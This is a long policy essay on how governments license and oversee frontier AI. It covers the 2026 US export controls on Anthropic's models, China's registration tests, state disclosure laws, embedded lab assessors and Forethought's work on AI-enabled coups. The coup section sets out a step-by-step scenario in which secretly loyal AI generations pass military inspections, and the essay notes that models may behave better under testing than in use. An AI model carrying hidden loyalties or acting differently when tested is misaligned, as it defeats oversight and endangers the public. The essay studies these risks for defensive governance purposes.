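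Companies also have a strong reason to please the regulator. A drug company earns most from its newest products, partly because patents expire, so even a rich company depends on its next approval. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a good reputation with the regulator can raise the chance of approval and shorten the wait. AI developers probably depend even more on their next product, since rivals can overtake a model within months.

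Control over the wait is valuable in itself. Suppose a finished model would earn $20 million a day until rivals catch up in 90 days. If the chance of approval is p and the decision takes d days, the model's expected earnings in millions of dollars are

p × 20 × (90 − d).

With a 90% chance of approval, that is $1,440 million if the wait is ten days and $900 million if it is 40. An official who dislikes the company can therefore cost it $540 million by delaying the licence rather than refusing it, and can blame a shortage of staff. To do as much damage by making refusal more likely, the official would have to cut the chance of approval to about 56%.

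The official can also set conditions, such as who may use the model first or which questions it must decline to answer. An official who wants to help a friend can approve a dangerous model quickly. This self-exemption is worse than ordinary neglect because customers may trust a model more once the government has approved it.

How far an official can favour some applicants over others depends on how well the tests measure danger. Drug regulators know most of what to look for, such as liver damage, and can count how often it happens in large trials. Carpenter and Ezell find that this method suits frontier AI poorly. Customers can modify a model after its approval, which makes it hard to say what the regulator approved. Nobody can put reliable probabilities on many of the harms, and a model may behave better in tests than in use. They conclude that the conditions for effective approval may not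 exist yet, although better testing could create them. Until then, a licensing official would often have to rely on judgement, which makes favouritism easy to hide.

### The June order and the June letter

The American case began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, whose cyberattack abilities alarmed officials. In May the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

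On 2 June President Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026). He told officials to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government would choose those partners together. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were covered, using a classified test of their cyberattack abilities.

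The order also provided that nothing in its section on frontier models should be read as authorising a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. But this provision covered only that section, and another clause preserved every power that agencies already had by law. Under a third clause, the order gave nobody any right they could enforce in court.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those existing powers. Its letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, a version of the same model with more safeguards. The order led Anthropic to shut off both models worldwide.

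Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers Lutnick relied on. One lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when a product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had advised companies that using software over the internet, without receiving its code, was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to grant the power over remote access that the letter relied on.

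The administration did give a security reason. In the letter, which Reuters obtained, Lutnick warned that Chinese and Russian military intelligence might exploit the models (Kim, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*, 2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that Amazon had told officials about a way to "jailbreak" a model, or trick it into ignoring its safeguards. According to the administration, Anthropic did not respond seriously.

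Anthropic answered that the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had described only a narrow jailbreak, and only verbally. It said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws. It also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set by statute. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger. The government could have published a summary of its evidence in response, but it published neither the order nor its reasons.

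This kind of letter is normally secret, but one covering every foreigner in the world was new. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department regularly writes to chip companies in private to stop sales to particular Chinese buyers.

The controls ended in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos to a list of named organisations, and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". According to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), the list included over 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). He kept the option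 of reimposing the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments.

Those commitments included detecting and fixing security risks, according to a DW report on a letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic also promised to give federal agencies its future frontier models to test before release, a step the order of 2 June had called voluntary.

### Limited releases and an unpublished framework

OpenAI received a request rather than an order. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only in the United States, and only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government (Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026)). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone. Twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

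In mid-July, CNBC reported that the government was now deciding which organisations got early access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, a choice the companies had previously made themselves. The White House replied that taking part was voluntary, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. (Early access can itself be a source of power, whoever chooses the recipients.)

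Officials finished the voluntary framework by their August deadline but did not publish it. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them", a White House official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The government had a good reason to keep its cyberattack tests secret, because a developer could train a model to pass a test it had seen. But the June order classified only the tests and the threshold, not the framework.

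Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported some of the framework's contents. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. Various officials take part in the review, rather than a single office. The framework excludes open models, which protects their developers from anyone who captures the review but also means the public gets no review of those models.

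Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft of the framework, while many smaller companies never saw the final version. Critics quoted by Nolan (2026) warned that Washington might be quietly deciding which companies got a head start. In September a coalition from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). Companies that know the rules have the kind of advantage Stigler described, because they can prepare while their competitors guess. But no evidence has emerged that the three companies asked for secrecy.

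In October Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Trump said it would consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force will also carry out an accord between the White House and six developers. Clayton may let the industry set up its own body to write safety standards (Daws, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, 2026). That body would resemble Ball's private regulators, except that Ball wanted several competing regulators that were independent of the industry.

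The task force told developers to report incidents and began work with a 120-day clock (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Congress has not passed a law requiring developers to get approval for a release. A developer can legally decline a review, but it must consider whether another letter might follow.

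### Abuse and the opportunity for it

Conner also wrote the best-known criticism of these measures, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Conner argues that the president now controls which standards the models must meet, who gets early access and when the models are released to the public, and that a programme isn't really voluntary if the government punishes companies that refuse to take part.

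The administration has most of an approval system as Carpenter and Ezell define it. Developers submit models for testing, and the June letter provides a veto, though officials have to find a legal basis each time they use it. OpenAI's agreement to a delay of less than two weeks is weak evidence that the system is voluntary, because it came exactly two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, though the administration can fairly answer that OpenAI may have shared its concern.

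It is harder to show that anyone has abused the system. Conner imagines the government giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election while denying it to the Democratic National Committee, or holding back a model to help a company the president's family has invested in. He also thinks officials could secretly demand changes to what a model says. He presents these as possibilities and accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

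The evidence about the government's motive in the June case is mixed. The Pentagon had been in a dispute with Anthropic since February, and if Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, the government left a comparable model alone. According to Bove, Politico also reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. That could explain why Anthropic got an order and OpenAI only a request, but an honest official might escalate after a refusal, as a vindictive one would. Amazon, which raised the alarm, is one of Anthropic's largest investors and had little to gain from a shutdown. The government also reviewed OpenAI's model, and it lifted the controls on Anthropic's model in under three weeks.

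The record shows that officials had ample opportunity to abuse the export controls and release reviews, but not that they used either for an improper purpose. A federal court did find abuse in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, but that dispute involved a different power.

### Two courts and one company

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and designated the company a "supply-chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might endanger military systems. The designation tests whether courts can restrain a government that uses a security power against one AI company, although it is not a licence.

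Anthropic challenged two designations made under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found one unconstitutional, as retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

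The government is right to be concerned, because an army that depends on software needs to know that the supplier won't change it in the middle of a war. But every company that updates its own closed models can influence them, so the same argument would apply to any of Anthropic's competitors and would not limit which company an official could target.

To prove retaliation, a company needs evidence of officials' motives. Anthropic had plenty because its quarrel with the Pentagon was public. A more careful captor would say nothing in public and cite a classified risk, leaving a judge with much less evidence.

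The rulings also came six or seven months after the dispute began, and courts that slow cannot protect a company from a release delay of 12 or 18 days. A customer of Anthropic sued over the June letter, arguing among other things that it exceeded the department's legal authority, but the department lifted the controls by its own decision. The 2018 export law makes such cases harder because it exempts decisions made under it from the usual statute for challenging federal agencies. A challenger must argue that officials exceeded their legal authority or violated the Constitution, not just that they acted unreasonably.

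### Commissioners a president can dismiss

The officials named in the June order all answer to the president, so dividing the review among them adds little protection. The traditional American alternative is an independent commission, whose members' fixed terms insulate it from the president.

In 1935 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could bar the president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission except for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed a commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter, saying that keeping her would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The administration argued that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, who has to answer to voters for how officials use it. Lower courts ordered her reinstatement. In September 2025, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that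 Trump could keep her out of office while it considered the case, including whether to overrule the 1935 decision.

That ruling alone is a serious problem for an AI licensing commission. If the president dismissed a commissioner for refusing a favour, she would miss every decision made during her lawsuit, and developers might release several generations of models in that time. Her colleagues would know why she was dismissed and might be less willing to refuse such favours themselves.

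The Federal Reserve may be a poor model for a licensing agency meant to be independent of the president. The Supreme Court suggested in May 2025 that the Fed is a special case because of its unusual structure and history, and a new agency would have no such history. A licensing law should therefore rely on people the president cannot dismiss, such as federal judges, to restrain the president, and treat commissioners' fixed terms only as an extra safeguard.

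### China's registration tests

China's licensing system has many of the written rules that the American one lacks. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, a company must register a generative AI service before offering it to the public if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which covers almost any chatbot. The government's stated aims are to promote the healthy development of AI and to protect national security, the public interest and people's rights. Registration usually goes as follows:

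1. The company tests its training data and its model's answers.
2. It sends a report to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, along with its test questions and a list of blocked keywords.
3. Provincial officials check the report and put questions to the model themselves.
4. The national office reviews the application and, if it is satisfied, adds the service to a public list.

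A company that builds its product on a registered model can follow a simpler local procedure.

A technical standard from February 2024 set out the tests for a model's answers. A national standard with similar tests replaced it in November 2025. The question counts below are minimums.

| What the test checks | Questions the company must prepare | Questions sampled | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
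| Whether answers are acceptable | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Whether the model refuses forbidden questions | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether it answers permitted questions | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The questions have to cover 31 risks. Some would worry people anywhere, such as discrimination, invasion of privacy and unreliable medical information. But the first on the list are political, including incitement to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. The third test includes questions about China's political system, history and heroes that the model has to answer acceptably, so a company cannot pass by making its model refuse to discuss politics at all.

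The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 600 by November 2025, so companies can still launch products, but political obedience is a condition of doing so. The written standard also leaves officials much discretion. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that the company had failed on its first attempt for unclear reasons, had to ask other companies what to do, and passed on its second. The process took months.

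Precise criteria can stop an official from favouring one company over another, but they don't stop a government from writing its own political interests into the criteria. They may even help it do so, because thousands of engineers can then enforce the policy without asking anyone. The system also gives the public limited protection against an AI that escapes human control, since most of the tests concern what a model writes.

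### Laws that require no permission

Three American states have chosen disclosure instead of approval. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks for managing serious risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and will add annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

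New York has also opened a registration system, but registering does not require passing a test of a model's outputs. None of the three laws lets an official veto new models.

This gives a captor much less leverage. A hostile governor could pressure the state's enforcers to pursue one company for every late report and ignore late reports from another. But New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company in its main category. By comparison, the 30 extra days in the earlier example cost a developer $540 million.

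Some protection also remains if the enforcers do nothing. A published framework stays public, so journalists, customers and rival states can compare a company's promises with its conduct. Confidential incident reports are less useful, because a captured agency can ignore them. Illinois's audits could help if the auditors are willing to criticise the companies that pay them, but they have the same conflict of interest as Ball's certifiers.

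However, a state that learns of a dangerous model before its release cannot use these three laws to block it. A report within 72 hours also does little for people the incident has already harmed. The laws limit the captor's gain well, but they cannot replace approval for a model whose first accident might be a catastrophe.

### Which limits held

In practice, the promise in the June order held for less than two weeks. Lutnick did not technically break it, because he used a different law. A binding promise needs to be in a statute and cover every power that officials might use instead, including export controls. Conner wants Congress to require disclosure and judicial review of any restriction on a model "regardless of the authority used", which would close this gap.

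Fixed criteria barely constrained anyone in Washington, because the threshold was classified and the framework's main terms had no clear definitions. In China they constrained companies much more than the government. Such criteria would be most useful if a legislature limited them to specific dangers, such as helping someone attack a power grid, and prohibited any test of political opinions. The government could publish the rule and keep the test questions secret. Experts the president did not choose could then check that officials scored every company's model the same way.

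Deadlines have a better record in medicine. Under a 1938 law, an American company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, received an application for the sedative thalidomide. She repeatedly stopped the 60-day clock by asking for more evidence, and meanwhile the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. If she had been less stubborn, automatic approval would have been a disaster. Congress ended it in 1962.

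A version of it still applies to drug trials. A company may start testing a drug in people 30 days after applying unless the FDA orders a hold, which the agency must explain in writing within another 30 days. Any longer delay is therefore a decision that somebody has to defend. The June order mentions a period of up to 30 days, but it does not say that a model may go ahead on day 31, and a developer cannot enforce the order anyway. With a real 30-day limit, the unfriendly official in the earlier example could cost the company at most $360 million by stalling, instead of $540 million. To cause a larger loss, the official would have to sign a hold and give reasons.

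If the department had published even a short summary of its reasons, outside experts could have tested whether GPT-5.5 had the same weakness, which might have settled part of the argument over Anthropic. Instead, the public learned only what was in Anthropic's statement and in letters that reporters obtained. Officials sometimes need to keep the details of a flaw secret until companies can fix it, but that only justifies delaying publication by weeks.

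Nobody has tried reviewing an order before it takes effect, so the case for doing so rests on how badly later review worked. Prior review would be fairly safe for an unreleased model, because the model could stay private for a few days while a judge heard both sides. It would be riskier for a model in public use, since attackers may already be exploiting it. American surveillance law offers a compromise. In an emergency, the attorney general can approve surveillance of a suspected spy without a warrant but has to apply to a court within seven days. That court has approved nearly all the applications it receives, usually after hearing only from the government. An AI version would need to let the developer argue its case, with a lawyer cleared to see secret evidence.

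None of these limits ended the June controls. Anthropic negotiated its way out of them, on terms that gave the government more access to the company's future models than before. Bove notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and would have found a long fight difficult. A smaller developer would have had even less to bargain with.

All of these limits apply to refusals, so they don't stop an official from licensing a friend's model, and the friend has no reason to sue. The FDA publishes its scientific reviews of the drugs it approves, so outsiders can see what evidence it accepted. An AI licensing agency should do the same for every model it approves, leaving out only information an attacker could use, and should let independent experts repeat the tests.

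## Whether one body or several should oversee the models

Outside experts need access to a model to repeat its developer's safety tests, and they learn much more if they can also watch its training. Central model oversight gives one body this kind of access continuously. It covers the models (including internal versions that the public never uses), logs of what they do, and test results. Governments have so far relied on agreements with developers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), for example, describes voluntary work with the American and British testing bodies.

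A captor could use the strongest systems months before anyone else. It could press developers to change their models' answers on politics in return for a good report. It could read customers' conversations if the logs included them. It could also hide evidence that an ally's model was dangerous, and nobody else outside the company would know enough to object.

Adding overseers, like adding keyholders to a shutdown switch, reduces some of these dangers and increases others. If three overseers all discover that a model is dangerous and each has the right to publish, captors can suppress the finding only by controlling all three. But a captor needs to control only one to get early use of the models. It therefore makes sense to let several bodies publish findings but give none of them free use of the models. Their staff can test the models on the developer's premises, with every query logged,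 without using them for their own projects.

### How AI could help someone seize a country

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that early use of advanced AI could help a small group, or even one person, take over an established democracy. They mean AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking.

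In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains that soldiers usually want to avoid fighting one another, so they side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore seize a radio station, announce that the generals support them and hope nobody says otherwise. A tenth of the army may be enough, even if most other soldiers prefer the old government, because none of them knows whether the rest would resist. This rarely works in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their comrades to be loyal too. Elected leaders have had more success removing the checks on their power one at a time, as in Venezuela, but they still need many people's help.

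If robots replaced soldiers and AI systems replaced civil servants, a ruler would not have to persuade anyone to cooperate, and strikes would lose their force. Davidson and his co-authors don't expect AI to be this loyal to leaders by default, because military systems will get a lot of scrutiny. But a president who commands the armed forces has a respectable reason to ask that military robots follow presidential orders, and in wartime few people may insist on exceptions. Davidson thinks programming them this way might be entirely legal in the United States today.

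AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, which would defeat the inspections meant to catch open ones. It could happen like this:

1. The chief executive of an AI company replaces its engineers with AI systems that obey the chief executive.
2. They build a new generation of AI that is secretly loyal to the same person.
3. Each generation builds the same loyalty into the next.
4. The army tests the company's systems, finds nothing wrong and puts them in charge of its weapons.

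A conspiracy on this scale used to need many people, any of whom might have talked, but the chief executive could carry out this one alone.

The last risk is exclusive access. A ruler's opponents can normally plan, campaign and hire experts about as well as the ruler can, but they could not keep up with someone who had far better AI. Companies already use models internally for months before releasing them, and this head start matters more as progress speeds up. If AI's abilities doubled every year by some measure, a company with a six-month lead would have systems about 1.4 times as capable as anyone else's. If they doubled every month, the same lead would make its systems 64 times as capable.

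Each of these risks makes the others worse. For example, a president with exclusive access to a highly capable AI adviser could ask it how to get loyal robots past a suspicious legislature.

### Whether a ruler could remove the safeguards

Forethought wants developers to keep logs that reviewers can search for suspicious patterns, and to train their models to refuse to help with coups. Auditors from outside the company should look for hidden loyalties in the model, its training data and the code that trained it. Security rules should apply to senior executives, who are best placed to insert a hidden loyalty. Companies should also share their best AI with several independent groups, so that no small group has exclusive access.

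Governments should make these measures compulsory, and legislatures should have their own technical experts. Governments that buy military AI should use several suppliers and make sure no single person can command enough of it to stage a coup.

Davidson and his co-authors accept that a leader powerful enough to attempt a coup could remove many of the safeguards first. But some, such as the terms of service in a contract between a company and a government, depend on more than one party. Many leaders would also seize power only if it were easy, so making it harder might prevent most attempts. And since nobody yet knows who will be in a position to seize power, even powerful people have a reason to support safeguards now.

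The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic weakens the point about contracts. The Pentagon could not rewrite the company's terms on its own, but it could label the company a supply-chain risk and look for a supplier with looser terms. Strict terms would protect the public better if every major supplier insisted on them, or if Congress wrote them into law. The point about easy chances is stronger, because it applies to people who have not yet decided to do anything wrong.

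Sceptics can also say that detection may improve as fast as concealment. Davidson and his co-authors agree, but point out that auditors could still fail if the company has better AI than they do or withholds its training data.

In April 2025 they stressed that all this depended on AI far more capable than anything then available, but that gap has since narrowed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluation nonprofit METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research, the ability that would let a chief executive do without engineers.

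### What rulers have learned from rival armies

Rulers who fear their own army have often built a second force outside its chain of command, such as a presidential guard or an armed police force. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. It resembles the advice to buy military AI from several suppliers, and it has a long enough record to study.

Erica De Bruin, a political scientist, collected data on the security forces of 110 countries between 1960 and 2010. In *Preventing Coups d'État* (2018), she found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who had counterbalanced the military with a second force, which she attributes to that force's resistance. She found no evidence that counterbalancing deterred attempts, and they became more likely in the year after a ruler created a new force. She has also warned that fighting between rival forces can grow into a civil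 war.

Two African cases show the benefit and the drawback of dividing armed force among several bodies. When members of Kenya's air force seized the national radio station in August 1982, the army and a paramilitary police unit defeated them. In Ghana, Kwame Nkrumah had built up a presidential guard regiment that regular officers resented, and the officers who overthrew him in 1966 counted it among their grievances.

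De Bruin's comparisons can't fully separate cause from effect. Rulers who expect a coup are the most likely to create a second force, which would make such forces seem more likely to provoke coups than they are. Rulers strong enough to create one may be harder to overthrow anyway.

The lesson applies to military AI only if at least one party's systems resist a plot. Filan suggested to Davidson that a plot would be harder if AI systems were as diverse as people. Davidson replied that it could be enough for 10% of the systems to be secretly loyal to the plotter, as long as the other 90% did nothing in a crisis.

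Suppose an army buys equal shares of its AI from five companies, and each company has an independent 5% chance of having built in a hidden loyalty. The chance that at least one has done so is 22.6%, compared with 5% for a single supplier. If one disloyal fifth of the AI can win because the rest stays passive, the army would have been safer with one supplier. If the rest resists, so that a plotter needs three of the five, the chance that enough companies are disloyal falls to about 0.1%, and all three would also have to serve the same plotter.

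An army that uses several suppliers has to decide in advance which AI systems should defend the constitutional government, and on whose orders. One danger is that systems built to fight one another could start fighting by mistake.

Counterbalancing is also limited as a model because a presidential guard protects whoever is president, including one who intends to stay in office illegally. Guarding against that kind of captor would require some of the AI systems to get consent from another body, such as a court, before following certain orders.

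### One project or several

A government could also oversee the most advanced AI by building it. A US congressional commission has called for a Manhattan Project for AI. Under such a programme, the officials responsible for finding the model's faults would also be responsible for its success, so they would be strongly tempted to exempt themselves from the rules.

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson weighed whether the West should have a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. A single project would end the race between American companies, each of which may cut its safety tests short for fear that another will release first. It would also pool their chips and researchers, and could use some of its lead over China to work on safety. But China might see the project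 as a threat and race harder.

The effect on security is also uncertain. If four companies each had an independent 10% chance of having their best model stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 34%. One well-guarded project could probably keep its risk below that. However, foreign spies would concentrate on it, and the government could order separate companies to meet the same security standards without merging them.

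The comparison is much clearer for concentration of power. With several projects, a company that suspects a rival's model of hidden loyalties has AI good enough to examine it, customers can switch supplier, and a president who wants something improper has to ask more than one chief executive. A single project removes these protections. Hadshar and Davidson tentatively concluded that merging the projects would be a mistake, largely for this reason. Forethought later advised governments to avoid a merger unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, and to build in protections against a coup if they go ahead.

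That exception could be important, because a single project might be less dangerous than competing companies about to lose control of their systems. But a binding limit on training for every company could slow the race while keeping the companies separate, so governments should try that first.

The number of projects may also fall without anyone deciding to reduce it. Davidson and his co-authors compare frontier AI to a natural monopoly, because a model is very expensive to train but cheap to supply to one more customer. The first company to automate its research might also pull far ahead of the rest. A government that wants several projects may therefore have to act to preserve them, for example by blocking mergers.

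An international project could divide control over a single system. William MacAskill, also at Forethought, and Hadshar have proposed Intelsat as a model. Eleven countries set it up in 1964 to run communications satellites. Comsat, an American company, began with about 61% of the votes. Important decisions also needed votes from other members, so the United States could block a proposal but not pass one alone. From 1973, no member could cast more than 40% of the votes.

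But Comsat also managed the satellites from day to day, and in an AI project that job would matter more than the votes. Whoever ran the data centre could copy the model or secretly retrain it. Other members would need their own engineers in the building, with access to the code and the training records. Bengio's network of laboratories would avoid this by having several systems instead of one.

### Assessors inside the companies

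Anthropic and OpenAI have recently started to let outside assessors work inside their offices. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Sam Altman then made a similar promise for OpenAI.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun work. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wanted outsiders to examine the evidence and report their conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require METR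 to redact certain sensitive findings.

Redaction can remove much of the evidence from an outside assessment. In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in it, and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information was confidential and could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say which ones depended on missing evidence. Readers therefore know which conclusions they can't fully check, but they have to trust METR about what the missing evidence shows.

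OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo and Transluce have published many of their terms, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* respectively.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six staff, with access like an employee's | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests |
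| What the company can remove | Certain sensitive findings; in the November study, any non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the assessor can say about the limits | Whether the company redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions affected its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how that affected its conclusions |

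OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. It approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether they get any further access. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

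METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one type and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than oversight. He welcomes the programme overall but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise.

Other critics focus on how little the assessors can see. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

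By early December Apollo was complaining too. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). Nightingale's researchers warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Whoever is right, the dispute shows that a company can weaken an assessment by interpreting its scope narrowly, without redacting any of the report.

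These arrangements give a captured government very little. The assessors don't answer to any minister, and the transcripts that Transluce will read come from training and evaluation runs, not from customers' conversations. The arrangements protect the public less well against the companies. Davidson and his co-authors expect hidden loyalties to begin in internal models, and they think the head of an AI company is the person most likely to insert one. That person can also influence how much the auditors see, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

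Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can bring complaints to it. An executive who wanted to suppress a finding would need that committee to stay silent. Giving a second full copy to a body outside the company would make suppression harder.

A month before the METR arrangement began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff, was too close socially to the company and had no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. The point about authority still holds, because no law yet requires Anthropic or OpenAI to keep its assessors, whereas bank supervisors have a legal right to be in the building. OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details, so OpenAI could end the access by not agreeing to them.

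Money creates a similar dependence. Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, which makes it more independent, but this arrangement would be hard to sustain on a larger scale.

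Legislators could fix much of this by giving assessors a legal right of access and paying them from a levy on developers. They would then have to keep the government from taking over the assessors. Several separate organisations should have this right of access, and no official should be able to choose which models they examine or see a report before the others do.

### Political neutrality as a condition of sale

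A government can also influence what models say by choosing which ones to buy. In July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order telling federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order cites, as an example, an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and Vikings. It does not regulate what companies sell to the public. A supplier can meet the neutrality requirement partly by disclosing documents such as the standing instructions it gives the model.

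Governments have to set some standard for what they buy, and Forethought also recommends that government AI not serve partisan interests. The risk comes from letting the government decide what counts as partisan. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, and a later president could name something else. A supplier that loses its contract for breaking the rule may also have to pay for removing its model. Because maintaining a separate model for the government is expensive, some companies might instead adjust the model everyone uses.

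The order allows exceptions for national security systems, where a model that favoured one party could do the most damage. A safer rule would ban all hidden political instructions, including in those systems. A panel appointed by both main parties would judge every supplier's model with the same questions.

### Models that refuse to help

If AI replaces the people who might have refused an illegal order, developers can try to train the AI to refuse instead. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how its Claude models should behave and forbids them to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such seizures have always needed, and to refuse even if the request comes from Anthropic. Claude is supposed to judge legitimacy by whether the process is fair, whether the power remains accountable and whether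 the action is open. OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, rules out using OpenAI's models to persecute people, conduct mass surveillance or erode participation in civic life.

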